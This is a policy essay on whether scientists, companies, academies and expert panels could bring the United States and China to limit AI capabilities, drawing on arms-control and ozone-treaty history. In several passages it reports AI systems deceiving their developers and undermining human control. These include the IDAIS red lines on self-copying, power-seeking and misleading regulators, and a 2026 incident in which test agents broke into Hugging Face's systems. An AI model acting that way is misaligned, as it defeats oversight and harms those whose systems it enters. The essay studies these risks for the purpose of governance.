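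Adler's account is stronger because it concerns where the idea came from. According to Cameron, Schelling, who had helped develop the idea, thought the 1972 agreements matched his own vision of arms control. But a treaty can match a theory even if some people backed it for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its supporters made it serve disarmament, stability and advantage at once. On that view, the scientists had to persuade only some of the people involved, while others backed the treaty because it helped their own side.

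The network passes the test of incentive, since its members wanted the limit itself and believed it would make nuclear war less likely. It also had reach, because respected people in both capitals asked for the same thing. Its leverage was weaker, because it depended on leaders' willingness to listen. Evangelista notes that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, whereas in the United States they had to compete with other groups. Prestige gave little protection to Franklin Long, one of the seven Americans in Moscow. President Richard Nixon rejected him as head of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defence, as Evangelista (2025) recounts in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*. Nixon still signed the ABM Treaty three years later. The scientists needed governments that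 already wanted a deal, and neither Pugwash nor the Harvard–MIT circle could have created parity.

The treaty also restrained less than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and Rani doubts that either country would have built large defences in the next few years without the treaty. Scientists helped to limit a weapon that looked unlikely to work, whereas a government would give up much more by limiting AI systems, which already work and earn money.

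Evangelista also doubts that the method would transfer easily to the United States and China. Pugwash was valuable partly because Soviet and American scientists had so few other contacts, whereas Chinese and American scientists have many. China's economy is also growing relative to America's, while the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese leaders would follow scientists' advice if the security establishment opposed it.

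### Why DuPont changed its mind

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of global capacity. For more than a decade it argued that the science was too uncertain to justify new rules, although it promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat.

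*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's later change of policy partly to a defeat in the 1970s. American consumer companies dropped CFCs from their spray cans, and the government then banned that use. Factories had too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers could keep selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected a ban. As a result, American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and DuPont learned that a limit in one country could help competitors elsewhere.

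The pressure eased in the early 1980s. New estimates put future ozone loss at only 2–4%, the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the models with rising production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

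DuPont announced its new position in September 1986. It said current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, so a worldwide limit would be prudent. Because CFC controls raised questions of trade and economic equity, DuPont argued, "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It also said it could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years if someone provided the incentives.

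A limit would provide those incentives. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so no customer would buy them while CFCs remained plentiful. The substitutes were also hard to make, and each required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. A global limit would turn a barely profitable commodity into a speciality product that only a few large companies could supply.

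DuPont's fear of domestic rules mattered too. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace. That fits its support for a treaty, since it preferred a moderate limit on all companies to a severe one on American companies alone. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten.

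The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise that froze CFC use in industrial countries at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so a producer couldn't escape the limit by moving abroad. DuPont's support had depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

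### How expert panels tightened the limits

The protocol's first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, and evidence that stronger ones were needed came within months. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Less than a week later, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

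A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't dispute how quickly DuPont acted, but they note that it had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so the new evidence only made it switch sooner. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs also warned colleagues that other producers might announce first and get the credit. Soon afterwards Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's CFC business, urged governments to ratify the protocol faster and start its assessment process at once (Glas, *Du Pont's position on CFCs*).

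That process made the treaty unusually easy to strengthen. Governments had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts. Atmospheric scientists on one panel assessed the damage. Engineers on another panel, many from companies that made or used CFCs, assessed which uses had a workable alternative. If the panels found that deeper cuts were necessary and possible, governments could vote by a large majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the decision bound every member without a new round of ratification.

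The engineers mattered because a government cannot easily check a company's claim that a ban is impossible. Falkner (2005) argues that companies helped make the ozone rules because they controlled innovation. DuPont had used that control when it dropped its research on substitutes. But companies that used CFCs had different interests and their own knowledge. Electronics manufacturers, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Because they didn't wait for DuPont's replacement, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Once engineers from such companies sat on the panels, producers were no longer the only judges of what was practical.

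Governments met in London in June 1990 and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also added two other ozone-depleting chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the CFC deadline for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. By then DuPont was encouraging American regulators to move faster.

### What DuPont still needed from governments

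DuPont had an incentive to support limits only on products it could replace. Some of its substitutes also damaged ozone, though much less, and it fought limits on those. In 1990 it told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace these substitutes. Congress restricted the substitutes anyway and taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce.

When DuPont, the largest producer, said that substitutes were possible, it became much harder for anyone else to argue that they weren't. The company had less influence abroad. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted only a limit that left some room for growth. Their own interest in the new market eventually changed their minds. Developing countries had no such interest, since the substitutes were expensive and their small producers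 couldn't make them. These countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast, so the treaty would have failed without them. In London, the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change.

Some political scientists credit the ozone rules to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists. Their account covers much of the same history, because they think the community had its greatest influence on the United States government and DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed public fear, scientific knowledge and commercial gain together. Governments responded to the fear and the science by threatening a domestic ban and then offering a worldwide market for the replacement, which gave companies a commercial reason to act. If an American law were about to limit frontier AI companies, they could have a similar reason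 to want China bound by the same rules. But DuPont could expect to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, and no AI company yet has a more profitable product to sell in place of more capable models.

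## AI safety researchers in the United States, China and elsewhere

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest thing AI has to Pugwash. They have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together five times since 2023, and each meeting has ended with a joint statement. Four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

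### What the scientists asked for

Nineteen people signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full text. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and "rein in reckless competition". They also proposed red lines, but didn't say what the lines were. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

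The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, defined them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for work on neural networks, joined the group. So did Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Under the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not:

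- be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which also rules out creating new systems of similar or greater ability
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence"
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
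- be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

All of these except the line on seeking power restrict what a system can do, so they are formally limits on capabilities, but they cover only particular abilities. A company could keep training better models as fast as it liked if none of them acquired the forbidden abilities. The line on self-improvement matters most for the pace of AI, because systems that improve themselves could advance very quickly. But a company could comply by having a person approve and assist with each step. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, a gathering of Nobel laureates in July 2026 made a similar demand, to prevent fully automated self-improvement unless people could monitor it and halt it if necessary.

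The third statement, from Venice in September 2024, came closest to asking that developers be required to wait for approval. Under its recommendations, reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a developer would write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. If a model passed an early-warning threshold, governments would have the option of requiring independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".

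The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about evidence that AI systems already deceive their developers and undermine human control. The scientists asked for mandatory safety evaluations, research on safer designs, and red lines that an international body would help to verify. By then they were describing the red lines as actions that AI must never take, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Such a limit is easier for a developer to accept than a ban on the ability to take those actions.

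The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. The statement is mostly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The scientists expected such people to gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to put these in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay would give others time to fix weaknesses before attackers got the model. During the delay, the developer could use the model internally and train a stronger one.

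| Meeting | Demands for safety work | Demands that could restrain capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration, audits, incident tracking | Shutdown of systems that cross red lines; proof of safety during training |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Registration of large training runs, joint research | Five red lines, enforced partly through access to world markets |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body, monitoring, funds for verification research | Optional expert approval before further training of the riskiest models |
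| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory evaluations and monitoring, research on safer designs | Verifiable red lines for AI's actions |
| London, April 2026 | National testing capacity, sharing of information on threats, screening of DNA orders | Delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities |

The Oxford and Beijing statements also called for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which might or might not slow them down. A company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $0.9 billion on safety, would have to cut its other research from $8.1 billion to $6 billion if its budget were fixed. If investors gave it another $3.15 billion, it could meet the target without cutting other research.

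None of the five statements asks for slower AI development overall. Hinton and Bengio have asked for that elsewhere, in an appeal to slow the development of superintelligence that more than 850 public figures signed, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Kervin's *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (2026) reported that Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues also wanted models that can hack to be cut off from the internet by default. That would contain a dangerous model, but its developer could still build a more capable one.

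### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has organised a separate, larger and more technical series of meetings. More than 100 people from 11 countries came to the first, on 26 April 2025. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from several governments' safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the participants agreed on.

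The document divides safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

The Singapore Consensus covers technical research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It excludes policy research and doesn't address how fast AI should advance. It treats rapid commercial progress as a fact that safety research has to keep up with. Its model for cooperation between rivals is Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information but don't build fewer aircraft as a result.

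The second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, and again left out policy research. Its contributors include researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 came mainly from universities and research institutes. According to the document, agreeing on research priorities helps everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That is probably why so many rival companies took part, which makes their participation weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit.

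### Contacts in Washington and Beijing

Disputes over chips and the race for AI leadership continued in 2026, but researchers kept meeting. In late April, three American policy researchers went to China to discuss the risk of people losing control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on this risk.

Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill on April 30. Two Chinese signatories of the dialogues spoke there: Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal joined them. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers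 could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring. Xue also said the real competition is to build the most capable and safest systems, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

### Would researchers push for restraint?

Many of these scientists have a strong personal motive to want a limit on AI capabilities. The Oxford signatories, for example, believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. But safety work gives researchers grants, jobs and laboratories, while a limit would give them only the protection everyone else gets. If a government offers to fund a joint research centre but refuses to discuss limits, many researchers will accept, and that may be the right decision.

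Some of these researchers also work for the companies a limit would restrain. Besides Zhang Peng and Li Hang, the signatories of the first four statements include Zhipu's chief scientist, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the red lines as the idea of outsiders who don't understand the technology. But their careers, and sometimes their fortunes, depend on their companies' success. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of those four statements, although researchers from both companies attended both Singapore meetings. Perhaps the organisers never asked them, but employees can also endorse a research agenda much more easily than a rule that could stop their employer's next model.

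The researchers have unusually good reach in both the United States and China. The dialogues publish the same demands in English and Chinese, and respected people in both countries sign them. Many of the researchers know each other's work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author.

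The scientists have less reach in Washington than in Beijing. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, whereas the best-known politician at the Venice meeting was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Sanders gave Xue and Zeng a platform in Congress but has no role in the Trump administration. Bengio and Hinton, the most famous Western signatories, both work in Canada.

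The researchers' main weakness is that they have little leverage. Gardels hopes that disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology can use their moral weight to counter the companies and governments that are racing ahead. These scientists have authority, and governments need their skills to judge whether a test is sound or a developer's safety case is convincing. But companies don't need academics' permission to train models. If academics refuse to advise a government, it will probably find other advisers or do without, and the academics will lose what influence they had.

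### Did any demand become policy?

Within two days of the Oxford statement, the American and Chinese governments had both signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. It called for international cooperation on AI risks, as the scientists had, but contained no red lines. The timing is poor evidence that the scientists influenced the declaration, because governments usually negotiate such texts well before a summit opens. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject that none of the Beijing red lines covers.

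The dialogues have more visible ties to government in China. Officials who heard the red lines in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xue, Zeng and Yao went on to help lead China's AI safety association. In July 2025, at a conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue there ended, China released an action plan for global AI governance with detailed safety proposals. *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, said it was unclear how China would carry them out.

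A year later Xi made his first known public mention of the risk of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The scientists may have influenced him, but DigiChina doubts that Chinese leaders mean what safety researchers mean by the phrase, because an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal expressed a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. Xi may also have got the idea from someone else. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and signed none of the first four statements, warned that July that people could lose control of self-improving AI. There is no public record of what Zheng told the Politburo, or of what the officials who met the scientists did afterwards. Evangelista could use Soviet archives to study Pugwash decades later, and even those left the question of its influence partly open.

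There is less activity on AI safety cooperation in Washington. Just before the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, Trump announced a plan for American dominance in AI with little regulation, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). At a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, the American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Former American officials did defend talks with China that month, but as a chance to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

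The official talks of September 2026 covered incidents, and American officials at the time expected the talks to cover testing before release. Both topics resemble the dialogues' milder demands, but neither government has explained how they reached the agenda, and both governments had their own reasons to raise them. Neither country's policy visibly reflects the demands that could restrain capabilities.

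### Could joint research help a rival?

Many security officials would object even to the safety work. Bucknall and colleagues examine four dangers. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help one country catch up with the other. It could reveal secrets, such as weak points in the computer networks that researchers study to estimate the risk of a cyberattack. And a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software.

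The worry about capabilities has some basis. Training models on people's judgements of their answers can make the models more useful as well as safer. Testers try to get a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be, and what they learn can also help improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

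The danger depends a lot on the type of research. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas and find that evaluations and infrastructure are harder to share safely than the other two. Evaluations can expose ways to improve a model, or sensitive knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, can serve harmful projects as well as safety research. Some work in both areas is still fairly safe, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content.

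Protocols, which are agreed procedures and standards, are better suited to cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. The new US–China incident channel lacks one such protocol, a common definition of an AI incident. Bessent expected the two governments to compare their methods for testing advanced models, but this may be harder because those methods could reveal more.

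Verification, which means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true, is also a promising area for cooperation. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in any one training run, and a Chinese company declared a run at 80% of the cap, American inspectors would need to confirm that number, but they wouldn't need the company's training data or the finished model. A method for checking the number wouldn't improve the model, and it can be limited to reporting what the two sides have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other could see.

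Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner that helps design the method could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Checks built into chips could require detailed knowledge of the hardware, though some proposed methods would work without it. American export controls on chips make cooperation on such checks especially awkward.

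Several of the paper's authors had an interest in finding areas where cooperation is safe. They include Bengio and people who worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The paper also compares only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Still, it explains why each area is more or less dangerous, and a sceptical official could check its argument on verification without trusting its authors.

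Both series of meetings have asked for this research. The Venice scientists wanted international funds to develop ways to check other countries' claims, including declarations of large training runs. The 2026 Singapore document recommends hardware that would let companies or even governments prove they are keeping commitments without revealing secrets. Of all shared safety work, verification would therefore do the most to make a limit practical, and researchers have a professional reason to want it funded.

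Cooperation between American and Chinese researchers would not make either government want a limit on AI capabilities, but it could help them verify one. The American and Soviet governments had already signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but they still needed a way of checking it that both could trust. In 1988, scientists from the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped bring the treaty into force two years later.

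## Scientific academies and international expert panels

Scientists who sign a joint statement on AI speak only for themselves, and nobody has to reply. A national academy of sciences has a counterpart in the rival country and a recognised channel to its own government, and it can keep talks going for decades. The US National Academy of Sciences used these advantages to discuss nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union and China. Academies have done much less on AI. Two new international panels now assess the science of AI for governments.

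### Private talks with the Soviet academy

The U.S. National Academy of Sciences is a private society, but its charter from Congress requires it to advise the federal government. In 1980 it set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to talk to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two sides first met in June 1981 and had held 30 meetings by 2004, according to *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (Schweitzer 2004).

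The participants agreed to issue no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, so that they could speak frankly. But CISAC kept American officials informed of its plans and of what happened at the meetings. The AI safety dialogues, by contrast, publish a statement each time. Publishing puts demands on the record but makes it harder for participants to admit doubts about their own government's policy.

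The American government already trusted CISAC's members with secrets. In 1988 they included a former chief of staff of the US Air Force and a former director of a nuclear weapons laboratory. Lowenthal (2011), the committee's director, explains in *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security* that they served longer terms than members of other academy committees so that they could build trust with the other side. Building that trust took years. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, recalled that the Soviet participants followed a tight script from the Kremlin until about 1987, when he first heard them disagree with one another.

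The talks may have had an effect well before that. In March 1983 the physicist Richard Garwin and Yevgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet side, discussed a ban on weapons in space at a CISAC meeting in Washington. That August the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov said he took the idea to a senior Soviet commander when he got home. In *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist von Hippel also credits the meetings with helping to persuade Moscow.

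The moratorium was a real limit on a military capability, though only the Soviet Union adopted it. But Velikhov and von Hippel both took part in the scientific exchanges of the 1980s and had reason to think well of them. President Ronald Reagan had announced his plan for defences against nuclear missiles a week after the March meeting, and the Soviet government may also have hoped that a pause would encourage Congress to oppose American weapons in space.

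The Soviet academy could also help outsiders get around a reluctant ministry. In early 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked to put seismic stations near American and Soviet nuclear test sites to study how to verify a test ban. The Soviet foreign ministry wouldn't accept the plan, so the group went to the academy. By July, American seismologists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site. Velikhov recalled that the Politburo still wanted more discussion after the Americans had arrived, but Mikhail Gorbachev let him carry on. The academy gave the project an official partner, but Velikhov's personal access to Gorbachev probably mattered more.

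### How the talks with China began

When Wolfgang Panofsky, CISAC's chairman, proposed similar talks with China in 1988, he was advising its government on a particle collider in Beijing, which gave him something to offer. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) reconstructs what followed, using Panofsky's diary and later Chinese memoirs.

That May, about 30 Chinese scientists came to hear him, including several who had designed the country's nuclear weapons. Zhu Guangya, who had led the technical work on those weapons, stayed away. The Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both men, arranged a lunch for them the next day. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces, before formal talks could open in October. During those talks, Zhu received a report every night and suggested what his colleagues should ask and say.

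The American participants were also briefing their government. State Department officials met them before they left Washington, and the US ambassador encouraged them when they arrived. They were still free to criticise American nuclear policy, as Panofsky did. The Chinese participants were government employees, and none of them directly questioned Chinese policy at the May meeting. The Americans had therefore reached people close to Chinese policy decisions, but could not easily tell whether a scientist was giving a personal opinion or an approved one.

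Hu Side, a Chinese weapons scientist, explained that a ban on nuclear tests above 10 kilotons would have little military effect, because the main difficulty in designing a weapon is its first stage, which usually yields less than that. He thought the superpowers should instead cut their tests to between one and three a year. Negotiators who wanted to cap the computing power used to train AI models would need similar advice, because a badly placed cap could still allow the most dangerous work.

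### Did China change its policy?

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. In doing so it gave up its claimed right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts for engineering projects. Panofsky thought CISAC's arguments against these explosions had probably helped change China's position, and Garwin credited the talks with persuading China to sign the test ban.

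Wang is more cautious, because the meetings were confidential and Chinese archives are mostly closed. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended peaceful nuclear explosions in the talks, did change his mind, but he said the reason was the pollution they would cause. When a Chinese scientist asked whether CISAC influenced American decisions, Panofsky said that "we can't be certain".

The Chinese scientists also used their knowledge of arms control to help China test weapons before a ban. When the United States proposed a comprehensive test ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to speed up its tests. China used the tests to perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads, and announced a moratorium hours after the last explosion in July 1996. A government or company that expected a limit on AI would have the same reason to hurry its next training run.

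The talks had a more lasting effect on Chinese institutions. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a permanent Chinese counterpart to CISAC. He recruited more staff to study arms control and helped make the physics of arms control a field in which students could train. Wang concludes that China acquired "a vested interest for arms control" as well as expertise. Neofunctionalists would expect this result, since cooperation had created a group whose work depended on further cooperation.

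Governments could still interrupt the talks. The meetings planned for 1989 or 1990 apparently did not take place, most likely because the National Academy suspended exchanges after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests. A programme of cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, which CISAC had helped to start, ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. CISAC did not depend on the government for money, and Panofsky said in 1988 that its budget came entirely from private foundations and general funds. The Pentagon paid about $5 million over 15 years for a separate series of US–Chinese nuclear talks, run by think tanks, before withdrawing its support in 2019. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attributes the withdrawal to declining Chinese participation and American frustration that China would not agree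 to official talks.

### What academies have done on AI

The American, Chinese and British academies do not appear to have issued a joint statement on advanced AI in 2025 or 2026. They may be talking privately, as CISAC did, and smaller joint projects could easily go unnoticed. The AI safety dialogue of April 2026 took place in the building of the Royal Society, Britain's academy, but the scientists there signed as individuals.

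The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 153 academies of science, engineering and medicine (InterAcademy Partnership, 2026), would be the obvious body to issue a wider statement. The global activities in the contents list of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) include work on science education, wildfires and sexual harassment in academia, but no programme on AI. The partnership's webinars or regional networks may have covered the subject.

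The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) brings together academies from a bloc that includes China, India and Russia but not the United States. It has issued a joint statement on AI, mainly about access and the use of AI for sustainable development. In it, the academies warn that a few countries and companies hold most AI capability, and that this concentration deepens the digital divide. An academy with that concern has a reason to be wary of limits on capabilities, because they could preserve the leaders' advantage.

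Academies can also be slow. After the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, an adviser to President Bill Clinton asked the National Academy for a technical study. The authors finished it in December 2000, but the academy's approval process and arguments over classification delayed publication until July 2002 (Garwin 2008, *Pief's Contributions to Arms Control and Nuclear Disarmament*). The study found that the treaty would make the United States safer even if other countries cheated as much as they could without detection. The United States has never ratified the treaty. In AI, a 19-month delay could make a study of the most capable models obsolete by the time it was published.

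### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated someone to advise Bengio, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

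IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China, but not the United States, among the nominating countries. The United States had backed the expert report's first edition a year earlier but declined to back the second.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that neither it nor its advisers endorse any particular policy. This makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to put their names to the same evidence. It also means that a government does not accept any limit on AI capabilities by nominating an adviser.

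### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, as Guterres stressed in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

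The United States requested a recorded vote on the UN's AI panel and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side (Desmarais, 2026). It objected that the panel's mandate went too far (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). China voted in favour. Despite the American opposition, two of the panel's 40 members come from the United States. China has members too.

The panel reviews existing research and can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects in addition to its annual report. Under its founding resolution, the annual report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel can't tell governments to stop training a certain kind of model. It could find that nobody knows how to keep such a model under control, and governments would then decide whether to stop training it.

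The UN's scientific panel on AI has already come close to making a case for limits on AI capabilities. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as saying at the time that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The preliminary report also says that governments face a dilemma, because by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

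In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI agents, and that safeguards were "not advancing at the pace of capabilities". Governments could respond to that gap by improving safeguards faster or by slowing the growth of capabilities. Panel member Qinghua Lu called for better safeguards. Neither Lu nor Bengio asked for slower development in the panel's announcement, although Bengio has done so elsewhere.

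Some critics think this neutrality has a political effect. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. This omission matters because limits on AI capabilities have to apply to somebody. A government that reads only that AI capabilities are outpacing safeguards could easily treat this as a natural trend, when a small number of companies decide to train each new model.

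The panel is also not fully independent. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report and helped start the AI safety dialogues, so when governments hear similar warnings from all three, those warnings come partly from the same person.

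### Why agreement on climate science did not produce agreed cuts

The best-known model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A full round of reports takes six or seven years. The UN's AI panel doesn't need government approval for its findings and reports every year. It can keep up with AI much better, but governments can ignore its findings more easily because they never agreed to the wording.

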